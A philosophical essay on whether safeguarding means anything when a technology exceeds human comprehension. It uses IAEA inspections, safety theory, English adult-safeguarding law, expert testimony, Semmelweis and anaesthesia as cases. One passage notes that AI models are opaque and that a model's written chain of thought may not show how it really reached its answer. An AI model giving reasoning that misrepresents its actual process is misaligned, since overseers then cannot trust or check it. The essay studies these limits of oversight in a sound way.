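# Whether Safeguarding Still Means Anything When a Technology Is Beyond Human Comprehension

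## What is a safeguard, and what would make the word meaningless?

A safeguard is a measure that people take to prevent, limit or reveal harm from an identified source. Examples include guard rails, circuit breakers, inspections, licences and the background checks that British schools run as part of "safeguarding" children. People who take such measures usually have some idea of what could go wrong. An electrician fits a circuit breaker because an overloaded wire can start a fire.

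Artificial intelligence (AI) raises doubt about how widely the word "safeguard" can apply. Protection seems to require someone who understands the threat and can monitor it. If a technology exceeds human comprehension, nobody meets that requirement, and talk of safeguarding people from it is empty. Whether this argument works depends on how strongly we read "understand", "exceed" and "empty". Here, comprehending a system means grasping it well enough to explain it, predict it and notice when it goes wrong.

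A safeguard usually involves a protected party, a guardian and a threat. The protected party is whoever the measure should keep from harm, the guardian is whoever does the protecting, and the threat is the source of the harm. At a swimming pool these are the child, the lifeguard and the water. The guardian can also be an institution, such as a food standards agency, or a machine, such as a smoke alarm, and people who fasten their own seat belts protect themselves without any guardian. A safeguard demands more of its guardian when the threat can adapt to it. A burglar may study an alarm to get past it, for example, so guarding against burglars is harder than fencing off a pond.

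Guardians exercise oversight when they monitor a system and have the power to correct or stop it. Monitoring alone falls short of oversight, as the nuclear case illustrates.

### Nuclear safeguards: what an inspector has to know

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs one of the most precisely specified systems of safeguards. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspection of their civil nuclear material. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary describes verification of that promise as the exclusive purpose of the inspections. The standard agreement, which the agency's board approved in 1971, sets a narrower technical objective. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes this objective as the timely detection of the diversion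 of significant quantities of nuclear material. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2022) defines diversion as the use of material that is under a peaceful-use commitment for a purpose the agreement prohibits.

A "significant quantity" is the approximate amount of nuclear material from which one cannot exclude the possibility of making a nuclear explosive. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore 2025) gives the current values as 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (20 percent uranium-235 or more), and 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium below that level. These figures allow for material lost in processing, so they are not critical masses, the amounts needed for a chain reaction. "Timely" also has a working meaning. According to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute (FDD 2017),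 inspectors aim to conclude that no significant quantity has gone missing over an accounting period, usually a year, and make periodic inspections within the year to rule out an abrupt diversion.

An inspector therefore has to know what the operator has declared, how to measure what is in the store, and how large a discrepancy matters. The inspector does not have to know how to design a bomb, because other people have already used the physics of weapons to work out that threshold. Nor does the inspector have to know what a government wanted with a missing canister, since the standard agreement extends to diversion "for purposes unknown". Safety work is commonly divided this way, with one group understanding the threat and giving a second group a threshold to watch.

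A weakness of this arrangement is that the people who apply the threshold cannot see when it is wrong. Moore notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium where the IAEA uses 8, because the two bodies make different assumptions about the adversary. Adopting the lower figure would require inspections about twice as often, which the IAEA, chronically short of money, cannot easily pay for, so the choice of number has become political. Moore argues that if a state could build a weapon with less than the official quantity, the system has an arguable "hole". Enough material for a bomb could then leave the building even if an inspector met every target on the schedule.

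Even a perfect inspector would supply only part of the protection. The IAEA says early detection lets it alert the world to potential proliferation, but other governments then have to act. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) argue that the peaceful use of nuclear energy depends primarily on the commitment of states rather than on the agency's safeguards, since the agency only verifies. Detection is also uncertain. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* reports that the agency's director of safeguards conceded it cannot be sure of finding every undeclared activity at an undeclared site, even with the wider access provided by a later agreement, the Additional Protocol. The agency's conclusions for 2024 reflect this limit. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*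 reports that the agency concluded that all nuclear material in 75 states remained in peaceful activities, but for another 61 it could vouch only for the material those states had declared.

So a safeguard can work even when the understanding behind it is partial, second-hand and spread across several institutions. This is some evidence against the argument, but the nuclear case is a favourable one because plutonium can be weighed, does not learn, and somebody once understood very well what it could do.

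### How ignorance bears on safety

Engineers traditionally define safety as the inverse of risk, where risk combines the severity of a harm with its probability. The philosophers Niklas Möller, Sven Ove Hansson and Martin Peterson rejected this definition in a 2006 article, *Safety is more than the antonym of risk*. They argue that safety also depends on the epistemic uncertainty about that severity and probability, which comes from lack of knowledge rather than from chance. Möller's *Analysing Safety* (2005) gives the underlying reason, which is that every evaluation of risk is an estimate and can rest on a great deal of evidence or on very little.

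Suppose that two drugs each carry a best estimate of one case of liver damage per 10,000 patients. Drug A's estimate comes from 200,000 patients, 20 of whom developed liver damage, and drug B's comes from a chemist's analogy with a related compound. The severity and estimated probability of harm are the same, so the drugs are equally safe by the traditional definition. Most people would reasonably call A safer, because its true rate is very unlikely to be three times the estimate, whereas B's could be fifty times the estimate without contradicting any observation. On this view, ignorance lowers safety even when no harm follows, so a patient who took B and stayed well was still less safe than a patient who took A.

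Engineering practice gives the view some support. Möller's thesis, *Safety and decision-making* (2006), argues that several standard principles of safety engineering, such as adding strength beyond the calculated load (safety factors), make sense only as ways to reduce uncertainty as well as risk. Hansson's *Safe Design* (2006) likewise observes that designers use such strategies to cope with hazards to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability.

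The risk analyst Terje Aven replied in 2009 that the traditional definition survives if risk is defined properly. If "risk" covers the possible consequences and all the uncertainty about them, no third component is needed, and "safe" can mean that the risk is acceptable. This definition is tidier and fits how regulators talk, but whether a risk is acceptable depends partly on the benefits, which safety seems to leave out. A desperate patient may reasonably accept an operation that kills one person in five because of its benefit, but that doesn't make the operation safe.

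Despite their disagreement, on both accounts ignorance about a technology counts against the safety of the people exposed to it. Neither account implies that people have no safety at all when a technology can't be understood, or that the word "safety" stops applying. Ordinary usage also suggests that safety comes in degrees. Boholm, Möller and Hansson (2015), in *The Concepts of Risk, Safety, and Security*, found that everyday English speakers often use "safe", "secure" and "risky" in the comparative, which the researchers take as evidence against treating these as all-or-nothing terms. If they are right, a measure that makes people somewhat safer from something they poorly understand can reasonably be called a safeguard.

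### Ways of failing to comprehend

A technology can exceed human comprehension in at least four ways, and they leave a guardian in quite different positions.

A mechanism is hidden when people can see what goes into a process and what comes out but don't know what happens in between. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) gives the standard definition. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly the steps that bear on whether the result is justified. It is *essentially* opaque to them if, given the person's nature, no amount of study could teach them all of those elements. Humphreys's main example is computer simulation, including programs in which many simple agents follow known rules. Large-scale patterns appear that nobody could have derived without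 running the program, and nobody can follow the details of how the program produced them.

The definition requires only one unknown element for opacity, so most machines count as opaque to most of their users. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that opacity comes in degrees, which seems right and is more useful to a guardian deciding how much to worry. Humphreys mentions an old question about whether the user of a scientific instrument must know what goes on inside it to know that its display is accurate. A guardian who relies on tests of a machine's outputs faces much the same question.

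If a machine works so fast that people understand it only after it has finished, their criticism is of no use. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, made this argument in a 1959 lecture, which *Science* printed the following year as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He granted that people may "sooner or later" comprehend the behaviour of any machine they can build, but worried that they would do so too late. He pointed to draughts programs that could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, and to a bottle factory, set to maximise output, that bankrupts its owner with unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

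Wiener draws a comparison with locomotor ataxia. A patient with this disease has sound muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand, because the limbs send back no information about their position. A guardian with a working off switch but no timely information is in the same state. Wiener concluded that people who cannot intervene once a machine is running had better be quite sure beforehand that the purpose they have put into it is the one they really want. Checking the purpose is still a safeguard, but it has to be done entirely before the machine starts.

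Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the best-known draughts program, answered in the same journal a few months later. "A machine is not a genie", he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History, *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that a machine has no will, that nothing comes out of it that wasn't put in, and that its apparent intentions are the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. More than twenty years after Wiener's lecture, Samuel wrote in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981) that Wiener's fears had turned out to be "largely unjustified".

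Samuel may have been right about machines and intentions, at least for the machines he knew, but the point about speed still holds. The bottle factory has no will, but it does exactly what its owner asked for, and the owner learns too late what that request meant. The 1981 verdict is evidence about the computers people had built by then, and it cannot establish what faster or more independent ones would do.

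A record can be too large to understand even when every piece of it is legible. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that tracks each molecule in a glass of water. It would produce "a mountain of computer tape", and one could search the tape for a long time without recognising the temperature. A guardian can make the quantity more manageable by sampling or by hiring more readers. But temperature is a property of the whole and appears on no single stretch of tape, so extra readers don't help until somebody tells them what pattern to look for.

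**Concepts no human could form.** The philosopher Colin McGinn introduced the term "cognitive closure" in a 1989 article, *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* A type of mind is closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot produce an understanding of it. A monkey may be able to grasp what a rat cannot, and McGinn saw no reason to think humans were exempt from such limits. His example was the link between the brain and consciousness, which he thought was perfectly natural but permanently beyond human understanding. Humphreys leaves open, in a footnote, how far humans could understand non-human categories of thought. More time or more readers would not help a guardian understand a technology that was closed to humans in this way.

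An animal can sometimes protect itself from a threat it cannot understand. A rat has no concept of toxicology, but rats that fall ill after eating a bait learn to avoid it. Pest controllers got round this with poisons that take days to act, so that the rat never connects the illness with the meal. The rat's safeguard works if the harm comes promptly and leaves survivors, but it fails against someone who understands rats well enough to delay the symptoms. Both the success and the failure are relevant to how people might guard against machines more capable than they are.

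AI can present several of these difficulties together. A trained model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers, called its parameters. Engineers write a procedure that automatically adjusts these numbers until the program does well on the examples or tasks its developers have chosen. Because nobody writes the numbers themselves, Samuel's picture of rules that the programmer lays down in advance fits such a model badly, and the model's mechanism is hidden even from its makers. An agent is a model connected to software that lets it act over many steps, for instance by running commands or sending messages, and agents add the problems of speed and volume. A chain of thought is the written reasoning that many models produce on the way to an answer. A guardian can read it, but the text alone does not show that the model reached its answer in the way described.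 It is much harder to tell whether frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, also works with concepts that no human could form.

### What "meaningless" could mean

The argument's conclusion is also ambiguous. Someone who calls safeguards against a technology meaningless might be making any of four claims, and each needs a different kind of support.

The strongest claim is that the phrase is **incoherent**, like "the largest whole number". Thinking about the words is enough to show that nothing could fit the description. A weaker claim is that such safeguards are **unachievable**, like a perpetual motion machine, which we can describe but physics rules out. Showing this would require a comparable result from mathematics or engineering about the limits of what guardians can do.

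Safeguards might instead be **unverifiable**, meaning that they may work but nobody could establish that they do. A mild real case is the 61 states for which the IAEA could vouch only for declared material. All the material in those countries may have been in peaceful use, but the agency could not confirm it. An unverifiable safeguard can protect people well without giving them any grounds for confidence.

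Finally, safeguards might be **empty in practice**. Committees meet and people sign forms, but the oversight is nominal because none of it could detect or change a bad outcome. For example, a compliance officer at a bank might initial a trading program's daily log without being able to read it or having the authority to halt trading. The bank could fix this by hiring someone who can read the log and giving that person the authority to halt trading. We can find out whether a safeguard is empty in practice only by examining the particular institution, and reform can fix the problem, which it could not do if the safeguard were incoherent.

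### The argument in numbered form

With these distinctions in place, the argument runs as follows.

- **P1.** People have a safeguard against a technology only if some guardian protects them from it or they protect themselves.
- **P2.** No human being can protect anyone from a technology without comprehending it.
- **P3.** No human being can protect anyone from a technology without monitoring it, and monitoring it takes comprehension too.
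- **P4.** A machine can serve as guardian against a technology only if some human being comprehends that technology well enough to check the machine's work.
- **P5.** Some technology exceeds human comprehension, now or in the foreseeable future.
- **C1.** Therefore nobody and nothing can protect people from that technology.
- **C2.** Therefore talk of safeguarding people from it is meaningless.

The step to C1 is valid. P2 and P5 together exclude human guardians and self-protection, P4 and P5 exclude machines, and P1 allows no other candidates. P3 is a separate reason for C1, so a critic who shows that people can protect one another from things they do not understand has answered P2 but must still explain how anyone would monitor such things. The example of the nuclear inspector partly answers P3, since the inspector can monitor plutonium with a scale and a threshold without having a theory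 of weapons, but the people who set the threshold needed that theory.

The step from C1 to C2 depends on the sense of "meaningless". C1 amounts to the claim that safeguards are unachievable. It would follow that they are incoherent only if P2 were true by definition, which it does not appear to be. If engineers seal a device that nobody comprehends inside a thick vault, the sentence "the vault protected the town" is intelligible whether or not it is true. The claim that safeguards are unverifiable requires only that nobody can monitor the technology well enough to tell whether they are working, so it could be true even if P2 is false. The claim that safeguards are empty in practice does not follow from the premises without evidence about what particular guardians do.

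The argument also requires P2 and P5 to be true under the same meaning of "comprehend", and the meaning may shift between them. P5 is easiest to defend if comprehension requires knowledge of every relevant step, since on Humphreys's account a good part of computational science already fails that test. But then P2 is hard to believe, because the nuclear inspector fails it too. If failing to comprehend instead means lacking the necessary concepts, as in McGinn, P2 becomes much more plausible, because a guardian with no concept of the threat has only its effects to go on, like the rat. P5 then requires evidence that some technology really is beyond human concepts, and complexity alone is not enough to show that. The working definition, which covers explaining, predicting and noticing faults, falls somewhere in between, and someone can meet part of it without meeting the rest. A mechanic may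 predict an engine's behavior reliably and hear at once when it is failing, but be unable to explain the combustion inside it.

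## Must the protected party understand the threat?

Parents cover electric sockets because a one-year-old will poke things into them and does not know what electricity is. A patient under general anaesthetic cannot notice if she stops breathing, so an anaesthetist monitors her. Carers keep a man with advanced dementia away from roads he no longer recognises as dangerous. None of these people understands the danger, but it still makes sense to say that others are protecting them. In England, practitioners should consider protection even for unborn children where there are concerns, according to the government's summary of changes to *Working together to safeguard children 2026* (2026).

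An argument that required the protected party to understand the threat would therefore fail. The numbered argument avoids this by requiring the protector to understand it instead, and the examples lend some support, because in each of them somebody else understands the danger. Infants, for instance, have adults to look after them. If a technology is beyond everybody's comprehension, everybody is in the infant's position and there are no adults. How serious this is depends on how much of what adults do to protect infants requires understanding the threat.

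### What English law puts in place of understanding

The *Care Act 2014*, which governs adult social care in England, requires a local authority to make enquiries under section 42 when it has reasonable cause to suspect that an adult in its area needs care and support, is experiencing or at risk of abuse or neglect, and cannot protect himself or herself because of those needs. The authority must make whatever enquiries it thinks necessary to decide whether anyone should act, and if so who and how.

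This test does not mention what the adult understands. The government's *Care and support statutory guidance* adds that the duty applies whether or not the adult lacks mental capacity, roughly the ability to make a given decision for oneself. Understanding a threat is only one of the things a person needs to fend it off. A bedridden woman may know how her carer is stealing from her and still be unable to stop it, while a man with dementia may be unable to stop the same theft because he doesn't know about it. The authority therefore owes both of them an enquiry.

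The Act then spreads the work of noticing and responding across several bodies. Each local authority must set up a Safeguarding Adults Board to coordinate the agencies involved and check that they are effective. People likely to hold information the board needs for this work must generally provide it on request. When an adult dies and the board suspects abuse or neglect, or when an adult survives serious abuse, the board must arrange a review if there is reasonable cause for concern about how the agencies worked together. Authorities also report their safeguarding activity to a national data collection, as *Safeguarding adults collection (SAC) data return, 2025 to 2026* explains. The authority must arrange an independent advocate for any adult who would have substantial difficulty taking part in an enquiry and has nobody suitable to help.

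Six principles for this work appear in the guidance rather than in the safeguarding sections of the Act. Empowerment means supporting people to make their own decisions. Prevention means acting before harm occurs, and proportionality means choosing the least intrusive response that fits the risk. Protection means support and representation for those in greatest need. Partnership means services work with one another and their communities, and accountability means they are open about what they do. On accountability, the Social Care Institute for Excellence (SCIE) says staff should ask themselves whether they are clear about who is responsible for each decision.

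Understanding still has a place in this scheme. As part of prevention, the adult should receive clear, simple information about what abuse is and how to recognise it. Staff should explain as much as each person can use, and keep protecting those who can use very little.

A case study in the guidance shows why a competent guardian with a duty is not enough without accountability. Mrs B, an 88-year-old woman with dementia, had given her only daughter a lasting power of attorney, the legal authority to manage her property and money. After a fall, Mrs B moved from hospital into a care home, and the sale of her house made her liable for the full fees. The daughter did not pay them. As the arrears grew, the home told the local authority, which alerted the Office of the Public Guardian, the body that investigates attorneys. Its investigators found that the daughter was not giving her mother money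 even for clothes or toiletries, which the home had been supplying from its own stocks.

Here the daughter was both the guardian and the threat. The people who caught her needed only an unpaid bill and somewhere to report it, not special insight into her character or motives. They were also lucky, because the home would have had much less reason to look if she had paid its fees promptly and misused the rest of the money.

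A statute and a chosen case study show how lawmakers and officials intend protection to work, but they provide little evidence of how often it succeeds. The provision for reviews after a death suggests that Parliament expected some failures. But the law shows that people can describe in detail and put into practice protection that doesn't require the protected party to understand the threat.

### Relying on people who know more

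Adults of sound mind depend on others in much the same way when they take a prescribed drug or cross a bridge. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) asks whether such dependence can be rational. He believes many things for which he has no evidence of his own, including that smoking causes lung cancer. He could collect the evidence for individual beliefs but not for all of them, and some of it might always be beyond him. He struggled with first-year calculus and suspects that he lacks the mathematical ability to follow the case for relativity.

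Hardwig's solution is that a layperson can have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for a belief. A patient who believes a drug is safe may know nothing about pharmacology, but she may know that her doctor trained for years and consults the trials. Hardwig thinks this makes her belief rational even if she could not understand or assess the trials herself. Denying this would imply that people become less rational as their culture learns more, because each person grasps a smaller share of what bears on their beliefs.

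Hardwig denies that the patient's reasons are evidence that the drug is safe. This is controversial because philosophers usually count testimony as evidence, and Almassi (2007) discusses the dispute in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*. Hardwig's condition on all reliance on experts matters more here. The patient may trust a doctor who trusts a specialist who trusts a research team, but the chain must end with someone who has the evidence. He also accepts that people cannot rationally defer to experts when they have no way to find out who the experts are.

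Hardwig requires the last person in a chain of trust to have evidence, by which he means anything that counts towards establishing the truth of the claim. That person need not have a full account of how the thing works. An inspector who has watched loaded lorries cross a bridge has some evidence that it will bear a lorry, even if she cannot explain the strength of steel. So if nobody comprehends a technology, it does not follow that every chain of trust ends in someone who is guessing, or that safeguards are empty. For the chain to be sound, somebody must be in a position to know that the protected party is safe, which may take less than comprehending the threat.

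Depending on others also makes people vulnerable, and Annette Baier put this vulnerability at the centre of her philosophy of trust. In *Trust and Antitrust*, she starts from the fact that people cannot always guard what matters to them. She cannot always watch her stamp collection or take her rubber tree on her travels, so she must often leave such things with others. As a first approximation, she called trust "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". In her later *Response to Olli Lagerspetz* (1997), she explained that "accepted" does not imply that the person chose to accept the vulnerability or had thought about betrayal. The chapter *Baier's Hume* says she starts from trust that is automatic and unchosen, and so has to explain why people later withdraw it.

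This fits infants well, since they trust their parents before they can choose anything. It also shows why trust alone is a poor safeguard. A baby may trust dangerous parents as readily as safe ones, and Mrs B presumably trusted her daughter when she signed the power of attorney. A guardian with the power to look after something can usually damage it too. The less the protected party understands, the more they need someone other than the guardian to notice the damage.

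### Choosing between experts when there may be none

Hardwig's layperson still has to decide whom to believe when the experts disagree. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, the judgement of those who assess or certify experts, signs of interest or bias, and track records. He discusses fields in which somebody is an expert. To see what evidence remains when nobody is, imagine a town council deciding whether to license a chemical plant whose central process no human comprehends. Dr X testifies that the plant is safe, and Dr Z testifies that it is dangerous.

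A novice can't check most of what experts say to support their conclusions. Goldman thinks the novice can still learn something from how experts debate. If Dr X rebuts every objection while Dr Z doesn't rebut Dr X's points, the best explanation may be that Dr X knows more. A quick and polished manner is weaker evidence, because coaching can produce it. In the council's case, the explanation is much weaker because neither witness has much relevant knowledge. The debate could still show that only one of them has read the plant's accident log, and close questioning might reveal that both are guessing.

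**Agreement.** Suppose that Dr Y now sides with Dr X. Goldman uses Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, to show when a second opinion should count. Let H be the claim that the plant is safe. A listener who hears both X and Y endorse H should multiply the odds on H by

[P(X | H) ÷ P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X, H) ÷ P(Y | X, not H)]

Here P(X | H) is the probability that X endorses H if H is true, and P(Y | X, H) is the probability that Y endorses H if H is true and X has endorsed it. Suppose X endorses such claims 80 percent of the time when they are true and 20 percent when they are false. The first bracket is then 4, which takes a listener from even odds to 80 percent confidence. If Y is just as reliable and reaches her view independently, the second bracket is also 4 and confidence rises to about 94 percent. If Y repeats whatever X says, the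 second bracket is 1 and her support adds nothing. Goldman shows that her support also adds nothing if she follows X only some of the time, provided she is as likely to follow him when he is wrong as when he is right.

When nobody has any insight into the process, each witness is as likely to call the plant safe when it is dangerous as when it is safe. Every bracket is then 1, so a letter with a hundred signatures gives the council no evidence about whether the plant is safe. The council may not realise this, because the letter looks the same whether or not the signers know anything.

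Degrees and professional accreditation show that established experts judged someone competent. Goldman treats them as another form of agreement, since examiners pass candidates who have mastered the methods and facts that the examiners consider basic. If no examiner understands the process, a certificate in it shows only that the candidate shares the examiners' beliefs. Qualifications in neighbouring fields keep some value, because good chemists will know that a leaking valve is a bad sign even if they don't know what happens inside the reactor.

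**Interests and biases.** A novice can often discover who is paying a witness without knowing anything about the subject. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 percent of those with drug-company sponsors. Some of that gap might arise because companies pay for studies they expect to go well, but it is large enough to make a reader cautious. When there are no experts, this kind of evidence remains more useful than agreement or certification. If the plant's owner employs Dr X, the council has a reason to discount his testimony, but that doesn't give it a reason to believe Dr Z, who may be honest and know no more than Dr X.

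Goldman suspects that track records provide the novice's best evidence. A novice may be unable to assess a claim at one time but able to check it easily later. Hardly anyone today could work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in the street there on that day will be able to see the answer. Likewise, a car owner who couldn't diagnose a fault can tell whether the mechanic's repair worked. Someone who repeatedly gets such questions right probably has knowledge that others lack, and the novice can establish this without acquiring that knowledge.

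The council could use the same method without any theory of the process. If Dr Z has correctly predicted the last twenty shutdowns, she evidently knows something, even if she cannot say why they happen, and the town has an expert of a limited kind. If neither witness predicts better than chance, the council will at least know from their records that it has nobody to defer to.

However, track records are least useful where the stakes are highest. Goldman admits that novices can only occasionally find them. A juror, for example, cannot leave the courtroom to look up a witness's past. Track records also help only if the outcomes are visible, frequent and prompt. If the plant has a 1 percent chance of a disastrous explosion each year, it has about a 90 percent chance of running for ten years without one. Dr X could correctly predict safety every year for a decade and still tell the town almost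 nothing about the danger it cares about most. Judging which successes are relevant to which risks may itself take some expertise.

If nobody understands a technology at all, a novice cannot learn much by consulting people about it. Arguments, agreement and certification lose most of their value as signs of expertise when nobody has any. Evidence of bias still helps a listener discount testimony, and a track record helps if people can see and count the harm. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes the public could simply leave an incomprehensible technology to specialists. It is less serious for protection against harms that appear early, because the novice can then check the results as well as the testimony.

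### The kind master

A protected party may have a legitimate complaint even if its guardian is competent and well-meaning. In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit considers a slave whose master is kind and never interferes with him. Pettit argues that the slave is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any moment without having to answer for it. He calls this condition domination. One person dominates another when he can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, and interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the interferer to consider the other's interests and opinions.

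This challenges the comparison with infants. People who come to depend on guardians whose decisions they cannot follow may avoid harm and yet live at the guardians' mercy. Pettit's case suggests that an adult could reasonably want more from the people in charge than to be kept unharmed. Infants lose comparatively little from such dependence, since they can make few choices.

One reply is that protection and freedom are different goods, and that a person can have either without the other. The kind master may really protect the slave from hunger and robbers, while a free traveller alone in a desert has nobody to protect her. The *Care Act 2014* also separates the two goods. It requires local authorities to have regard to the need to protect people from abuse and neglect and, as a separate item, the need to keep any restriction on their rights or freedom to the minimum necessary. The second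 item would be redundant if protecting people already included leaving them free.

The guidance concludes that being safe is only one of the things people want. It describes two brothers with mild learning disabilities who lived among piles of rubbish in their late parents' house. Fraudsters had targeted them, but after the fraudsters were convicted, the brothers refused further help from social services. Their social worker kept calling every couple of weeks and offered help on their terms. After almost a year, the brothers asked about supported housing, and they later moved. Forcing them out might have reduced the risk sooner, but it would have taken away the control over their lives that they had been defending.

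Protection and freedom can also support each other, as when a court protects someone by restoring their freedom. According to NCVO, which advises voluntary organisations, courts can do this for adults at risk who have mental capacity but whose autonomy has been compromised by something else.

Pettit could accept that protection and freedom differ, since he needs to show only that the slave is unfree. But the example also bears on safety. The slave's protection lasts only as long as the master's kindness, and the master may lose his temper, go bankrupt and sell him, or die and leave him to a crueller heir. So even a slave who never came to harm was less safe than someone whose guardian had to answer to a court. Accountability therefore limits domination and also removes some of the danger that the guardian poses.

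### A narrower requirement

The protected party need not understand the threat, but someone answerable to them must still be able to tell whether the protection is working. An infant or a woman with dementia cannot personally call a guardian to account, so a guardian counts as answerable if others, such as an advocate, an inspector or a court, can do so on their behalf and the guardian has to respond. Both conditions are necessary. A kind master who watched his slave's health closely could recognise failure but would answer to nobody, while a committee that answered to everyone would provide only nominal oversight if it could not recognise failure.

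The premise applies to safeguards that people have reason to rely on. A safeguard that nobody can check, such as a sealed vault, may still work, but if the vault began to leak, nobody would know to repair it.

A guardian may need far less understanding than the numbered argument demands to tell whether protection is working. Mrs B's care home could tell from a ledger. But this is very hard when the harm comes late, happens only once, or looks like success until it is too late to act. Anyone arguing that an incomprehensible technology leaves people without protection must therefore show both that nobody can explain it and that everyone in a position to respond would miss its failures.

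## Can protection work when nobody understands the threat?

Doctors have often found that a treatment worked before anyone could correctly explain why, so medicine is a good place to test P2, the premise that protecting people from a technology requires understanding it. Childbed fever was a disease rather than a technology, but the doctors who fought it also had to protect people from a threat they didn't understand, and they left unusually good records.

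### Hand-washing in Vienna

In the 1840s, childbed fever, a severe infection that follows childbirth, killed many patients in the two maternity clinics of Vienna's General Hospital. From 1840 the first clinic trained medical students and the second trained midwives. The clinics took turns admitting women, usually for 24 hours at a time, so a woman's clinic depended largely on when she arrived. The James Lind Library's *Ignaz Phillip Semmelweis studies of death in childbirth* describes this arrangement as an accidental controlled trial.

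Ignaz Semmelweis, who became assistant physician in the first clinic in 1846, published the clinics' figures in 1861 in *The Etiology, Concept and Prophylaxis of Childbed Fever*. In 1846 the first clinic lost 459 of its 4,010 patients, or 11.4 percent, while the second lost under 3 percent. At the second clinic's rate, about 1,200 fewer of the first clinic's patients would have died from 1841 to 1846. For those six years, doctors could see the gap but could not explain it. Official commissions proposed causes and the hospital acted on them, but the gap remained. Semmelweis even had women give birth lying on their sides, only because the second clinic did so.

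In March 1847, Semmelweis's colleague Jakob Kolletschka died after a student pricked his finger with a knife during an autopsy. The damage in Kolletschka's body matched what Semmelweis had seen in the dead women. Semmelweis concluded that "cadaverous particles" had killed them all, and that doctors and students were carrying the particles on their hands from autopsies to the maternity ward. Hands washed with ordinary soap still smelled of corpses, which he took as proof that particles remained. From mid-May, he and the students washed in a chlorine solution before examining patients. In 1848, the first full year of washing, 45 of the first clinic's 3,556 patients died, or 1.27 percent, slightly below the second clinic's rate.

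A modern recalculation supports the result. Stang, Standl and Poole (2022), in *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology*, used monthly records to calculate the first clinic's mortality as 11.3 percent from July 1840 to October 1846 and 2.0 percent from June 1847 to February 1849. They also point to an awkward dip to 4.9 percent in the winter before washing began. Semmelweis explained that another assistant, Breit, had held his post in those months, and that Breit and his students rarely took part in autopsies. Mortality rose to 18.3 percent in April 1847, when Semmelweis returned to the ward and the autopsy room, so the dip supports his account.

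The records have other faults. Before the washing began, the hospital sometimes moved sick women out of the first clinic in large numbers, which hid some of its deaths. Healthier women also tried to avoid the first clinic because of its reputation, which probably exaggerated the difference between the clinics. But Stang and colleagues consider it unrealistic that the clinic faked its low figure for 1848 by moving patients. They calculate that it would have had to send away another 360 women who later died, eight times the number of deaths it recorded.

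Semmelweis did all this without germ theory, about 30 years before Louis Pasteur cultured the bacterium *Streptococcus pyogenes* from the blood of a woman with the disease. Gaps in his own theory led to deaths. Because he thought the danger came only from corpses, he had examiners wash in chlorine once, on entering the labour room, and with soap between patients. In October 1847 they began their rounds with a woman who had a discharging cancer of the uterus. Eleven of the twelve women then giving birth died, as many deaths as his table gives for the whole month. He then required chlorine washing after any examination that might contaminate the hands. In November nearly everyone in one room died after the clinic admitted a woman with a discharging knee. Semmelweis blamed particles in the air, and the clinic isolated such patients from then on. A correct theory might have spared many of these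 women, but he was able to improve the rule without one because he could see where people were dying.

A defender of P2 can reply that Semmelweis did comprehend the threat, at least partly. He knew what carried it and what destroyed it, and he could predict roughly what would happen if people stopped washing their hands. This is fair, but it makes P2 much less demanding. If a guardian needs only to find something that people can change and that reliably changes the outcome, P2 rules out protection from a technology only when guardians cannot find even that.

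Semmelweis's ignorance of the mechanism also made the safeguard hard to defend, and people may neglect a safeguard that works if nobody can explain why it should. To accept his results, colleagues had to abandon the prevailing theories, which blamed the disease on bad air or atmospheric and cosmic conditions, before anyone could offer a replacement. Stang and colleagues think this is one reason he failed to persuade his peers, along with his 13-year delay in publishing a full account and his habit of insulting opponents. *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis* notes that the earliest published results covered only seven months, three of which showed increased mortality. Carl Braun, who took over as assistant in 1849, rejected Semmelweis's account and was not conscientious about prevention, according to a note by the book's translator.

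### A century and a half of anaesthesia

General anaesthesia is closer to the case in the numbered argument because the technology itself is the source of danger. William Morton gave the first successful public demonstration, with ether, in 1846. In January 1848 Hannah Greener, a 15-year-old English girl, inhaled chloroform so that a surgeon could remove a toenail, and she died within about two minutes of the start of the operation. Gravenstein (1999) observes in *Let No Patient be Harmed by Anesthesia* that the man giving the chloroform could do little to monitor her except look at her and perhaps feel her pulse.

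Nobody then knew how chloroform makes people unconscious, and researchers still disagree about how anaesthetics do it. Propofol, a common injected anaesthetic, is usually said to work through receptors for GABA, a chemical that damps down nerve activity. Kale, Goldstein and Pandit (2026), in *Are “GABAergic” Agents Really So Selective for GABA?*, reviewed 310 laboratory studies and found that propofol affects two other targets at lower concentrations than it affects GABA receptors. Most of the drugs they examined acted on several targets at similar concentrations. They favour the view that anaesthesia comes from many sites at once, rather than from one main target for each drug.

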